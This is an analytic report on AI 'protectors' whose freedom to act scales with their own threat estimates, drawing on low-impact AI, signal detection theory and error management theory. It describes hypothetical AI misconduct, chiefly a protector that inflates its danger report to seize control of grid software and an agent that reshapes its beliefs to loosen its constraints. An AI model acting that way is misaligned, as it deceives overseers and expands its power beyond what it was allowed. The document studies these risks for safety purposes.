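# How an honest protector comes to overestimate threats when missed catastrophes cost more than false alarms

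## A protector whose freedom to act depends on its own danger estimates

A protector is an AI system or an institution whose task is to detect and prevent catastrophes. Missile-warning crews, epidemic surveillance offices and intelligence services do this work today, and an AI could do it across far more cases than any of them. A protector can miss a catastrophe or raise a false alarm, and the miss is nearly always penalized more heavily, since people forgive a needless evacuation sooner than a warning that never came. A protector judged this way may come to see more danger than there is. Its overestimation is honest if it reports what it believes and is not trying to influence anyone. Honest overestimation is most worrying where the protector's own estimates determine how forcefully it may act.

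Suppose an AI screens 10,000 possible threats a year, such as a strange order to a DNA-synthesis company, an intrusion into a power grid's software, or a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The base rate of real threats is 1%, so 100 cases are real and 9,900 are harmless. A hundred real threats of this kind a year is surely too many for any country, but the round number keeps the arithmetic easy. For each case, the AI reports a threat estimate, which covers how probable the harm is, how severe it would be, or both. The more danger it reports, the more it is allowed to do. It can ask a human to look again if its suspicion is faint, and it can freeze bank accounts, close a laboratory or cut a region off from the internet if its suspicion is strong.

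A miss is a real threat that the AI does not act on, and a false alarm is an intervention against something that was not a threat. The designers fear misses far more, so they assign 99 penalty points to each miss and one to each false alarm. With 100 real threats and 9,900 harmless cases, an AI that never acts gets 9,900 points from its misses, the same total that an AI that acts on everything gets from its false alarms. The AI can do better than either only by telling real threats from harmless cases. If it catches 90 of the real threats and raises 500 false alarms, its total falls to 1,490.

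Whether the AI's probabilities deserve trust depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the cases that the AI puts at 10%, one in ten should turn out to be real. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a broader version, in which the probabilities over a set of cases should sum to the number of events that occur. The AI's 10,000 estimates should therefore sum to 100. If they sum to 400, the AI is reporting four times the danger that exists.

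### Why a protector needs an exemption

Tying force to reported danger may look like an odd way to run a safety system. It follows fairly naturally, though, from an older idea about keeping powerful AI in check, which is to penalise an AI for changing the world much at all. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as a formula:

U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, such as filtering spam or curing a patient's cancer. R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts against u. Armstrong and Levinstein bound u but not R, so a big enough disruption always lowers the AI's total score by more than the task could raise it.

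Measuring R takes a point of comparison, and they chose the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. In their set-up the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. "The AI stayed off" is then a possible event, and one can ask what the future would probably look like if it happened. Next comes a list of millions or billions of unrelated variables, among them the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their definitions takes the largest shift in probability that the AI's being on produces for any combination of values:

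R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

X means the AI is on, ¬X means it is off, and V_w is the values of all the listed variables in a possible world w. An AI that seizes power would disturb many of those variables at once, and R would reflect this. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), most later work on side effects also sets a baseline, often one in which the agent does nothing, and penalises departures from it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the formula and adjusts the weight automatically, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a safe one.

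R does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, which is a problem for a protector. If a city would have burned without the AI, the burnt city is the baseline, and saving the city counts as an enormous departure from it. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If a single low-impact AI is asked to aim the laser that would deflect the asteroid, the low-impact requirement stops it from doing so.

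Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They are wary of this plan because a million small reductions might produce no action, and the next might skip the useful range and produce dangerous behaviour. In some settings, no safe range may exist. A protector seems especially ill-suited to this tuning, because the largest interventions its task could require are about as big as those the penalty is meant to prevent. Even at small scale, a penalty reduces some useful action along with harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a trial in which language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty on such harm cut its rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

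The alternative is to exempt the effects one wants. Armstrong and Levinstein propose leaving the content of the AI's message out of the calculation of R, so that its advice can have large consequences but the AI can't have influence in any other way. They concede that the message could still be very dangerous. They also split the asteroid job between two AIs, Alice and Bob, each of which supplies one coordinate for the laser. Alice's goals concern only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so her coordinate changes nothing and she is free to give it. Bob's goals likewise concern only worlds in which Alice is off. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is running, and a system built to watch for threats would probably notice.

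A broader exemption would cover whatever follows from the task's success. The wiki article *low impact* objects that this "seems to allow too much". If the task is to paint cars pink, the exemption would cover people noticing their pink cars, which everyone accepts, but also self-replicating nanomachines in the paint that keep replicating after the job is done. Separating acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones requires a judgement about what is good, and low impact was appealing because it seemed not to need one. For the AI in the running example, "whatever stopping the threat requires" might cover closing one laboratory or shutting down a national network. The exemption therefore needs a limit, and an obvious way to set it is by the size of the danger, which the protector itself estimates.

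### Two permission rules

Permitted impact is how large a change to the world the protector is allowed to make. From here on, we use two simple, hypothetical rules for setting it.

A threshold rule lets the protector act if the probability it reports exceeds some number t. If t is 5%, the protector can't intervene when it reports 4%, but it can intervene without limit when it reports 6%. The rule doesn't take the severity of the threat into account.

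A proportional rule grades the permission:

allowed impact = k × probability × severity

Severity is the harm the threat would do if it were real, measured in the same units as the protector's own disruption, such as millions of dollars. The constant k is the amount of disruption the overseers will accept per unit of expected harm. If k is 0.5, the protector may cause up to $100 million of disruption in response to a 10% chance of a $2 billion disaster. For a 1% chance of the same disaster, the limit is $10 million. For a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster, it is $100 million again.

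Either rule can be added to Armstrong and Levinstein's formula by penalizing only the part of R that exceeds the allowance, A. The protector's score is then U = u − μ × max(0, R − A). Under the proportional rule, A is k × probability × severity. Under the threshold rule, A is zero up to t, and above t it is as large as the intervention requires.

Both rules fit common sense, since almost everyone would accept sealing off a city if plague were nearly certain, but not over a one-in-a-thousand suspicion. But the probability in each rule is the protector's own estimate. Some of this dependence was there from the start, because the AI calculates R itself, with its own probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein note. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, make the same point about the whole field, since any agent has to judge its impact through a necessarily imperfect model of the world.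 They add that overestimating impact is the safer error, because the agent then does less than it could. When a threat estimate sets how much the protector is allowed to do, overestimating becomes the more dangerous error, because it lets the protector do more, whether or not the overestimate is honest.

Naiff and Goel also describe the kind of decision such a protector would face, in which a model predicts that someone might commit a crime. They conclude that the system should leave the person alone, because restraint would have a high impact and debatable, perhaps slightly positive, value. Under a threshold rule, the same restraint becomes permissible as soon as the reported probability passes t.

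### Honest, accurate and calibrated

An overseer who worries about the danger estimate used in the rule will probably first ask whether the protector is telling the truth. That question conflates honesty, accuracy and calibration, but a protector can have any one of these without the others.

A statement is honest if it matches the speaker's belief, and a belief is accurate if it matches the facts. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used this difference to test language models. They count a statement as a lie if it differs from what the model believes and the model intends the listener to accept it. A false belief, sincerely stated, is only inaccurate. They asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms to find its belief, then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false. None of the models whose results they show was explicitly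 honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Newer systems have since replaced those models, so the percentages are dated, but honesty and accuracy still don't guarantee each other, and a protector that never lies may be badly wrong.

Designers also cannot take a protector's honesty for granted. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its trainers can check those answers, but not its answers about sunshine, which no instrument recorded. An AI that reports its real best guess and one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would rate as true can score equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that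 no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. This report therefore treats the protector's honesty as an assumption, to see how much can go wrong even when it holds.

Unlike honesty and accuracy, calibration can only be judged over many cases. If the AI reports 10% and the threat turns out to be real, the report may still have been a good one. Even perfect calibration over a long run doesn't show that the reports are useful. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and is right each time. The other announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. In the running example, an AI that reports 1% for all 10,000 cases is also calibrated, because 100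 of them are real threats. But it has no sensitivity, meaning its reports don't separate real threats from harmless cases. It may also be dishonest, if it privately knows which 100 are real.

A well-calibrated protector can also be badly wrong about a single case. *Truthful AI* (2021) points out that a calibrated system could assign 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. Similarly, a calibrated protector could assign a 90% chance of danger to nine real threats and one harmless case, and it would then have the same freedom to act in the harmless case as in the other nine.

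The errors may also be concentrated in the cases with the highest stakes. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 cases concern severe threats and that the base rate is 1% among severe and minor cases alike. If an AI gives every severe case 5.5% and every minor case 0.5%, its estimates sum to 100, the correct total, but it overstates the probability of severe threats by a factor of 5.5. Checking each stated probability separately would expose the error, since only 1% of the cases marked 5.5% are real. Höltgen requires probabilities used in decisions to be calibrated within each group of cases with the same stakes, which also guards against this error.

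Strategic inflation, unlike honest overestimation, means reporting more danger than one believes there is in order to gain something, such as a wider mandate. Suppose that a protector in Oslo and a protector in Lisbon each report a 40% chance of an attack on the power grid, on evidence that supports 10%. The Oslo protector believes 40% because its training has left it overestimating the danger in such cases. The Lisbon protector believes 10% but reports 40% because that figure will let it take control of the grid's software. By Ren and colleagues' definitions, the Lisbon protector is lying, while the Oslo protector is inaccurate. If they were asked neutral questions with nothing to gain from the answer, the Lisbon protector might report 10%, unless it suspected a test, but the Oslo protector would still report 40%. Naiff and Goel describe an intermediate case, in which an agent has an incentive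 to alter its own model of the world until it believes whatever loosens its constraints. That agent would report what it believes, but its beliefs would serve a purpose. The Oslo protector has no such purpose and would report 10% if it could see that 10% was right.

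## Where to set the alarm when misses cost more than false alarms

A protector can judge danger accurately even if nearly all its alarms are false. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the protector should act on threats that it considers very unlikely, and most of those threats will turn out not to be real. To judge whether a protector is too fearful, we therefore need to know how many false alarms an accurate one would raise. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate that number. Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory. Psychologists and biologists later adopted it because an animal that hears a rustle in the grass has much the same problem as a radar operator who sees a faint blip.

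### Two overlapping curves

Suppose the AI in the running example combines everything it knows about a case into one suspicion score. A DNA order might score higher if the sequence resembles part of a known pathogen, and higher still if the customer has no laboratory address. Harmless cases vary in score because some innocent customers order odd sequences. The scores of harmless cases form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The scores of real threats form another bell curve of the same width, with a higher average.

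The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the usual measure of sensitivity. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the score can't distinguish real threats from harmless cases, while at d′ = 4 the curves hardly overlap. Suppose the AI has a d′ of 2, so that harmless cases average 0 and real threats average 2. Then 16% of harmless cases score above 1 and 16% of real threats score below 1, and reading the scores more carefully won't sort those cases correctly.

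The AI still needs a cutoff, a score above which it acts, and d′ doesn't determine where that should be. A sentry hears no better in wartime than in peacetime, but in wartime he challenges fainter noises, so he catches more intruders and also raises more false alarms. Lowering the AI's cutoff has the same two effects, and raising it reverses both. The best cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common real threats are.

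### Why the threshold is 1%

Let p be the probability that a particular case is real. If the AI does nothing, its expected penalty is p times the cost of a miss. If it acts, its expected penalty is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × cost of false alarm < p × cost of miss

which rearranges to

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

The right-hand side is the optimal alarm threshold. At 99 to 1 it is 1/100, or 1%. It would be 10% at 9 to 1, and 50% if the two errors were equally bad. The base rate and d′ don't appear in the formula because the AI has already used them to work out p.

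To get from a score to p, the AI needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often real threats produce that score than harmless cases do. On a graph it is the height of one curve divided by the height of the other. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the case is real:

odds of a real threat = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The base-rate odds are 1 to 99. A score that real threats produce ten times as often as harmless cases therefore gives odds of 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Combining this with the threshold formula gives an equivalent rule, stated in terms of the evidence. The AI should act when

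likelihood ratio > (share harmless / share real) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)

In the running example, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/99 = 1. The rarity of real threats and the great harm of missing one happen to cancel, so the AI should act whenever a score is more typical of real threats than of harmless cases. The cutoff is a score of 1, halfway between the averages, where the curves cross.

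The cancellation depends on the base rate. If only one case in 1,000 were real, the alarm threshold would still be 1%, but a case would need a score of about 2.2 to reach it, and the AI would catch only 44% of the real threats. An AI that kept its old cutoff of 1 would be acting on probabilities as low as 0.1%.

### Eighty-four threats and 1,571 false alarms

With the cutoff at 1, the AI catches 84 of the 100 real threats and misses 16. It also acts on 16% of the 9,900 harmless cases, causing about 1,571 false alarms. Of its 1,655 alarms, about one in twenty is real. No one can do better with this evidence and these penalties, though most people would consider the record dismal.

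The table compares this result with other thresholds and with better evidence, at the same base rate and the same penalties.

| d′ | Alarm threshold | Real threats caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real | Penalty points (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 98 | 4,950 | 2% | 5,180 |
| 2 | 1% | 84 | 1,571 | 5% | 3,140 |
| 2 | 7% | 50 | 225 | 18% | 5,180 |
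| 2 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 67% | 8,940 |
| 3 | 1% | 93 | 661 | 12% | 1,320 |
| 4 | 1% | 98 | 225 | 30% | 450 |

An AI with a 50% threshold acts only when a threat is more likely real than not. It makes 95 mistakes a year, while the AI with the 1% threshold makes nearly 1,600. But the penalty for the AI with the 50% threshold is almost three times as high, because 90 of its 95 mistakes are misses.

As long as d′ stays at 2, an AI can catch more real threats only by raising more false alarms. If it catches 98 threats, it raises 4,950 false alarms, and if it keeps false alarms down to 225, it catches only half of the threats. At d′ = 4, it catches 98 threats with 225 false alarms. In the example that introduced the penalty points, the AI caught 90 threats with 500 false alarms, so its d′ must have been about 2.9. With a d′ of 2 and the same number of false alarms, it would have caught only 64.

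Improving the AI's sensitivity requires better evidence, because telling it to be more careful or less jumpy only moves the cutoff. If it had a second source as informative as the first, with independent errors, adding the two scores would raise d′ from 2 to about 2.8.

### Nesse's smoke-detector principle

Doctors spend much of their time suppressing the body's defences. They prescribe drugs against pain, fever, cough and vomiting, and patients usually come to no harm, which suggests that the body didn't need the defence. Randolph Nesse, a researcher in evolutionary medicine, wondered why natural selection left these responses so easy to trigger, and found the answer in signal detection theory. On a page of his website, *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he recalls that he did not at first believe his own calculations, which showed that if a defence does the body little harm, false alarms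 will vastly outnumber responses to real danger, even in a perfectly designed body. He writes that the first clear statement of the idea was in *Why We Get Sick*, his 1994 book with George Williams. He returned to it in a 2001 paper in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*.

He named it the smoke-detector principle. Burnt toast and a house fire can put similar particles into the air, so an alarm that catches every real fire will also go off for some burnt toast. Johnson and colleagues (2013) use the same example to introduce error management, a related theory about decisions in which one kind of error does more harm than the other.

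*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) describes an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and prevents an attack that would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should flee whenever the probability of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%.

Nesse's formula divides the cost of the response by the cost of the harm. It looks different from the one derived above because it counts the calories spent running even when the lion is real. Running therefore saves 9,900 calories if there is a lion and wastes 100 if there isn't. The cost ratio is 99 to 1, the same as in the example used throughout, but measured in calories.

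Nesse concludes that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms, but that figure holds only for noises right at the threshold. The animal also runs from louder noises, which are more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms must be lower. If lions make 1% of the noises and d′ is 2, the share would be 95%, as in the running example. At a d′ of 4, it would be 70%.

The mathematics is fuller in an earlier paper, Nesse (2005), in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. There a panicked flight costs 300 kilocalories and an attack costs 300,000, so the animal should run at a probability of one in a thousand. Nesse then works through several pairs of overlapping curves, starting with a d′ of 2, equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cues, and a harm ten times as costly as the defence. The best system responds to 98.6% of the dangers and to 57.9% of the harmless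 cues, and 37% of its responses are false alarms. (By his own table of costs, the likelihood ratio at the cutoff should be 1/9 and not the 1/11 he uses, but correcting it only lowers the 37% to 35%.)

When the harm is a thousand times as bad as the defence, the best system responds to 99.3% of harmless cues and misses only four dangers in a million. If only one cue in ten signals real danger, 89% of its responses are false alarms.

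Nesse next raises d′ from 2 to 4, and the share of false alarms among all responses falls from 89% to 65%. He calls this a small improvement and says the system still responds to harmless cues as often as before. That can't be right, because the 65% figure is possible only if the response rate to harmless cues drops from 91% to about 21%. The share of dangers missed rises slightly, from 0.04% to 0.07%. Better evidence always makes it possible to reduce both errors, but a system that was already catching nearly every danger does best to use the improvement to reduce false alarms, even if it misses slightly more dangers.

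A doctor and an evolutionary biologist may therefore disagree about whether a patient's anxiety is excessive. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary explanations, points out that "excess" means different things in medicine and evolutionary biology, because natural selection reduces the net harm from mistakes rather than their number.

### Where the principle stops applying

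Nesse's 2018 article limits the principle to cases where responding does little harm, failing to respond does great harm, and the danger is uncertain. Some defences can themselves do serious harm. Nesse's 2005 paper gives the examples of fever, which becomes much more dangerous once it is high enough to cause seizures, and diarrhoea, which can kill through fluid loss. When too much defence is worse than too little, the best system limits its response somewhat.

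Many of a protector's interventions can do serious harm if the threat isn't real. Cutting a region off from the internet, for example, could stop hospitals and payments. If doing so needlessly were a quarter as bad as missing the threat, the alarm threshold for that step would be 20%. Asking a human to look again takes only a few minutes, so a miss may well be more than 99 times as bad as a needless request. Using the same ratio of harms for every intervention would set the threshold too high for mild steps or too low for drastic ones.

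The cost of a false alarm also includes whatever the response interrupts. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models how animals use the alarm calls of other species. In the model, an animal that flees spends energy, and if no predator is near, it also loses time it could have spent feeding. Small costs of this kind can add up. Many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although Nesse observes that the chance of a fire engine needing a given hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000. He suspects that the lost parking is worth far more than the easier access, and that the towns would be safer if they put meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

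The threshold also depends on how much harm the response prevents. If fleeing saved the animal only half of the 10,000 calories, the threshold would double to 2%. Nesse (2004), in *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?*, a collection of scientists' own proposed laws, included this principle in his First Law, which says the body should respond when the defence costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If a protector would probably fail to stop an attack, the attack must be more likely before acting is worthwhile.

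All these calculations use invented numbers. Nesse writes that he could find no data on how signals of danger and background noise are distributed for any biological defence. He infers that the two must usually be separable, since our defences are not going off all the time. He also infers that a defence such as anxiety must do little harm compared with the harm it prevents. That reasoning assumes that the defence is well tuned, so it can't be evidence that it is. Almost any rate of false alarms would be optimal for some ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, so showing that a particular protector's rate is right requires estimating those costs separately.

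### When frequent false alarms are a malfunction

The body does sometimes set its pain alarm wrong. In *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, Nesse and Schulkin (2019) distinguish pain caused by a faulty system from pain that is normal but useless on a particular occasion. They argue that much of the pain that seems excessive is normal, because too little pain often does far more harm than too much. People born unable to feel pain damage their skin and joints, partly because they don't make the small shifts in posture that would protect them, and they die early. But the smoke-detector principle doesn't explain all of the chronic severe back pain that 10% of people in the United States report.

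Nesse and Schulkin suspect that some chronic pain comes from a mechanism that adjusts the pain threshold. After an injury, the surrounding tissue becomes more sensitive, which discourages movement while it heals. Repeated pain can lower the threshold further, which may also be useful, because repeated pain can mean that the body's protection is inadequate. But a lower threshold leads to more pain, which can lower the threshold again. They speculate that the body has safeguards against this loop and that chronic pain may develop when those safeguards fail.

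Panic disorder may develop in a similar way. A narrow escape from a predator is good evidence that predators are nearby, so it makes sense to become jumpier afterwards. According to Nesse's 2005 paper, people respond to a panic attack as though they had escaped a real predator. The next attack then comes more easily, and some people stop leaving the house. The first false alarm may have been normal, and the malfunction was treating it as evidence of danger. Drugs that block panic may help partly because the threshold for panic can rise again when there are no further attacks.

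A defence can also malfunction because a cue no longer means what it used to. In the past, low blood pressure nearly always meant dehydration, and retaining fluid was the right response. When a failing heart pumps too little blood, the drop in pressure makes the kidneys retain fluid, which strains the heart further. In signal-detection terms, the costs haven't changed, but the likelihood ratio is out of date. An AI that learned to recognize attacks on power grids from one decade's software could make the same mistake with the next decade's software.

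Frank (2023), in *Disease from opposing forces in regulatory control*, puts more weight on the harm false alarms do to the body. Danger calls for a fast, strong response, but fast triggers are prone to false signals, so the body also needs strong brakes. Frank attributes diseases of immunity and of fear to how easily these two strong opposing forces become unbalanced.

People can't tell from a count of false alarms which kind of system they have, and if they go by the count they may switch off a good one. An overseer who dismissed all 1,655 of the AI's alarms would be right about nineteen times in twenty, but would let through 84 real threats that the AI had caught. Nesse warns doctors about this kind of mistake, because a cough suppressant may do no harm to a long run of patients and then cause pneumonia in one who has just had surgery. Marks and Nesse (1994) similarly warn in *Fear and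 Fitness* that a drug that permanently abolished all anxiety could be very harmful.

### A low threshold does not need a high estimate

The smoke-detector principle determines when to act, given the probability of danger, but it gives no reason to raise that probability. In the lion example, p is the actual chance that a lion made the noise, and an animal at the threshold runs from something it should regard as 99% likely to be harmless. The great harm of a miss already lowers the threshold to 1%, so raising p as well would count that harm twice.

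An accurate AI in the running example would therefore raise its 1,655 alarms while estimating, on average, about a 5% chance that each threat is real, because 84 of them are. If its estimates averaged 40%, the smoke-detector principle would not justify the overestimate.

Overestimating threats also makes the AI worse at its job, as measured by the designers' own penalties. Suppose it honestly believes that the odds of danger are ten times what they are, so it estimates about 9% when the true probability is 1%. If it keeps its threshold at 1%, it now acts on cases whose true probability is only 0.1%. It catches 98 of the real threats, 14 more than before, but its false alarms rise from 1,571 to about 5,540, and its total penalty rises from 3,140 to about 5,700. The heavy penalty for misses justifies many false alarms, but these extra ones add more to the total than the 14 extra catches remove.

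An observer may be unable to tell which of the two causes produced an animal's false alarm. Nesse notes that an impala doesn't calculate probabilities and needs only some mechanism that gauges how likely the danger is. An impala will run from the same rustle whether it has a low threshold or overestimates the chance of a lion.

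## Whether unequal costs distort beliefs or only choices

Suppose two security guards, Marta and Idris, work in identical office towers. One evening each smells faint smoke and orders everyone out. In these towers, one such smell in a hundred comes from a fire. Marta knows this, but she evacuates because she considers a missed fire 99 times as bad as a needless evacuation. Idris evacuates because he thinks there is a 50% chance that his tower is burning. People watching from the street would see the same thing at both buildings.

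The smoke-detector principle justifies Marta's low threshold. Error management theory, which evolutionary psychologists built on the same signal-detection mathematics, seems to go further and imply that natural selection should have produced minds like Idris's. If unequal costs are enough to distort beliefs, any protector that fears misses will overestimate danger.

### The argument for biased minds

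Psychologists have documented many ways in which people misjudge evidence, such as ignoring base rates. Haselton and Buss, who proposed error management theory in 2000, asked in *Biases in Social Judgment* (2003) whether such biases are design flaws or design features. Haselton and Nettle derived the theory's central claims mathematically in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006).

The argument begins with unavoidable errors. A stick in the grass can look like a snake, so any rule for telling them apart will sometimes fail. People also have to judge things they can't observe, such as the intentions of a stranger who may be hiding them.

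The next premise is that the two possible errors are rarely equally harmful. Jumping back from a stick wastes a little energy, while stepping on a snake can be fatal. Sometimes the false alarm is the worse error. Haselton and Nettle point out that scientists usually consider a false discovery worse than a missed one and set their statistical tests accordingly. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues think there is essentially no chance that any two errors did exactly the same harm throughout evolution.

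If one error does more harm than another, selection favours animals that make the milder error more often in order to make the worse one less often. Both the theory's proponents and its critics accept this. The proponents infer from it that minds hold biased beliefs, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that most if not all psychological biases fit the pattern.

That last step doesn't follow, because selection acts on what animals do, and an animal that thinks like Marta runs from the same noises as one that thinks like Idris.

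### What counts as adopting a belief

Haselton and Nettle's snake example shows that unequal costs can justify an action without justifying the matching belief. One object in ten is a snake and the rest are sticks. Moving away from a stick costs 1 unit, and letting a snake come too close costs up to 50. At 50, they calculate, the animal should adopt the belief "snake" even though a stick is more than five times as likely, given the evidence. But the factor of five is a likelihood ratio, which measures only how much more typical the evidence is of sticks than of snakes. Sticks are also nine times as common, so a stick is about 50 times as likely, and the chance of a snake is about 2%. That is enough to justify jumping away, but the calculation gives the animal no reason to believe that it is probably looking at a snake.

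Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, Marta believes her tower is on fire, because she behaves as if it were, although she would put the chance at 1% if asked.

Their measure of bias is also misleading. They call a decision unbiased if the agent acts whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1, and biased if it uses any other cutoff. The best cutoff for the AI in the running example happens to be exactly 1, so it would count as unbiased while raising 1,571 false alarms and missing 16 threats.

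McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 1 is neutral only if real and harmless cases are equally common. They imagine an airport guard who searches everyone in a certain kind of clothing because 99% of terrorists wear it and only 20% of other people do. The likelihood ratio is almost 5, but even if one passenger in ten were a terrorist, which is far higher than the real rate, a passenger dressed that way would still probably be innocent.

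### Behavioural bias and cognitive bias

McKay and Efferson mainly object that error management theorists don't distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. They define a trivial and an interesting version of each.

A behavioural bias is trivial if someone merely does one thing more often than another, such as calling heads more often than tails. It is interesting if, over many occasions, they make some kinds of error noticeably more often than others. A cognitive bias is trivial if someone merely thinks some states of the world are more probable than others. Anyone who doubts that the world will end in the next five minutes has a bias of this kind. A cognitive bias is interesting if the person's beliefs differ systematically from those of a Bayesian, who believes exactly what the available evidence supports.

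The accurate AI in the running example is biased in its behaviour but not in its beliefs. It raises about 98 false alarms for every miss. If its alarm threshold were 50%, its beliefs would be just as accurate and it would be treating the two errors as equally bad, but its behaviour would be biased the other way, with 90 misses and 5 false alarms.

McKay and Efferson use the example of George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose he minds a missed opportunity so much more than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. Suppose also that 2% of women are interested, and he knows it. He will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time, even though his belief about his chances is accurate.

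Even a moderate difference in costs can produce behaviour that looks strange. A cost ratio of 9 to 1 lowers the alarm threshold from 50% to 10%, which is most of the distance it can fall. McKay and Efferson observe that if error management theory only predicts behaviour of this kind, it reduces to a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

Behaviour is also poor evidence of what someone believes. In a second model, McKay and Efferson give an agent beliefs about how probable the danger is, how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, and whether the two errors differ in severity at all. Strengthening any of these beliefs makes the agent more cautious, and a large rise in one can hide a fall in another. If a guard starts evacuating a building more readily, he may think fires are more likely, or he may have learned that there is a nursery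 on the tenth floor, which would make a missed fire worse.

### When a false belief would pay

Error management theory's conclusion still follows if we add the premise that something stops the animal from forming accurate beliefs or from acting on them at the right threshold.

People expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does. Haselton and Nettle explain this bias by arguing that it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to estimate the arrival correctly and then get ready early, so a bias toward early estimates helps only if some error is inevitable. They don't settle why error would be inevitable, but they suggest that the brain circuitry for accurate inference in every domain may require too many resources.

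An animal may also be unable to adjust its choices to unequal costs. Perhaps Idris can't bring himself to send 2,000 people out into the rain for something he considers unlikely, so he acts only if he thinks the chance of fire is at least 50%. Multiplying the odds of fire by 99 would then correct his behaviour exactly, because odds of 1 to 99 would become even odds and he would evacuate for the same smells as Marta.

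*Born to be Biased?* (Jefferson, 2017) suggests that unrealistic optimism could help in a similar way. If something is well worth attempting at a 20% chance of success, a realistic person already has enough reason to attempt it. Believing that the chance is 40% may just make the risk easier to take.

If Idris also lowered his threshold to 1%, he would count the harm of a missed fire twice and evacuate for smells with about a 1 in 9,800 chance of coming from a fire.

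Johnson and colleagues accept that an animal could manage its errors through cautious-action policies, as Marta does, if it could estimate costs and probabilities accurately. They think real animals often can't, because they lack the information or the capacity to process it. A biased belief may also have needed fewer resources, worked faster, or evolved more easily from existing brain machinery. And selection can't take a population through a worse design to reach a better one, so the population may have been left with the bias. These are good reasons to think false beliefs could have evolved, but showing that a particular bias evolved this way needs separate evidence. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), also accept that a cognitive bias can be optimal, but they insist on distinguishing it from a bias in outcomes.

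### A model and an experiment

Efferson, McKay and Fehr, in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020), modelled a line of people who decide one after another whether the world is dangerous or safe. Each person receives a private signal, sees what earlier people chose, and updates by Bayes' rule. ("Evolution" here means the change in beliefs along the line, not natural selection.) Unequal costs alter what people choose at a given belief. To make beliefs move consistently in the wrong direction, Efferson and colleagues had to add a separate fault, which was that people perceive danger signals more often than they realise.

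Suppose people think that a signal is right with probability q, but that in a safe world they perceive the safe signal with a probability of only q − α. In a safe world, belief in danger then rises on average if and only if

current belief in danger < α / (2q − 1)

If q is 0.6, people expect danger signals 40% of the time in a safe world and 60% of the time in a dangerous one. An α of 0.2 makes danger signals as common in the safe world as people expect them to be in the dangerous one, so belief in danger keeps rising on average, however high it already is. If q is 0.9 and α is 0.1, people perceive danger signals 20% of the time when they expect 10%. Belief in danger then rises on average only while it is below one in eight, and above that it tends to fall, as it should. (Efferson and colleagues treat 0.1 as the largest α possible at that value of q, but by their own definition it could be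 as high as 0.9, and from 0.8 upwards belief would always tend to rise.)

In simulations with unequal costs, simulated people often chose as if the world were dangerous while believing it probably wasn't. The model can't show whether a long history of unequal costs would produce the faulty perception, because Efferson and colleagues built α in as an assumption.

They also ran an experiment with the same setup, with 670 people in 20 sessions at the University of Zurich. In each round a monitor rolled a die out of sight to set the colour, which was red with a probability of one-third and blue otherwise. The other participants, usually 34 of them, guessed the colour one at a time, each after seeing a private signal that was right 60% of the time. Each session had five rounds, for 100 sequences in all. The eight treatments covered every combination of equal or unequal costs, visible or hidden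 earlier guesses, and two ways of wording the payoffs.

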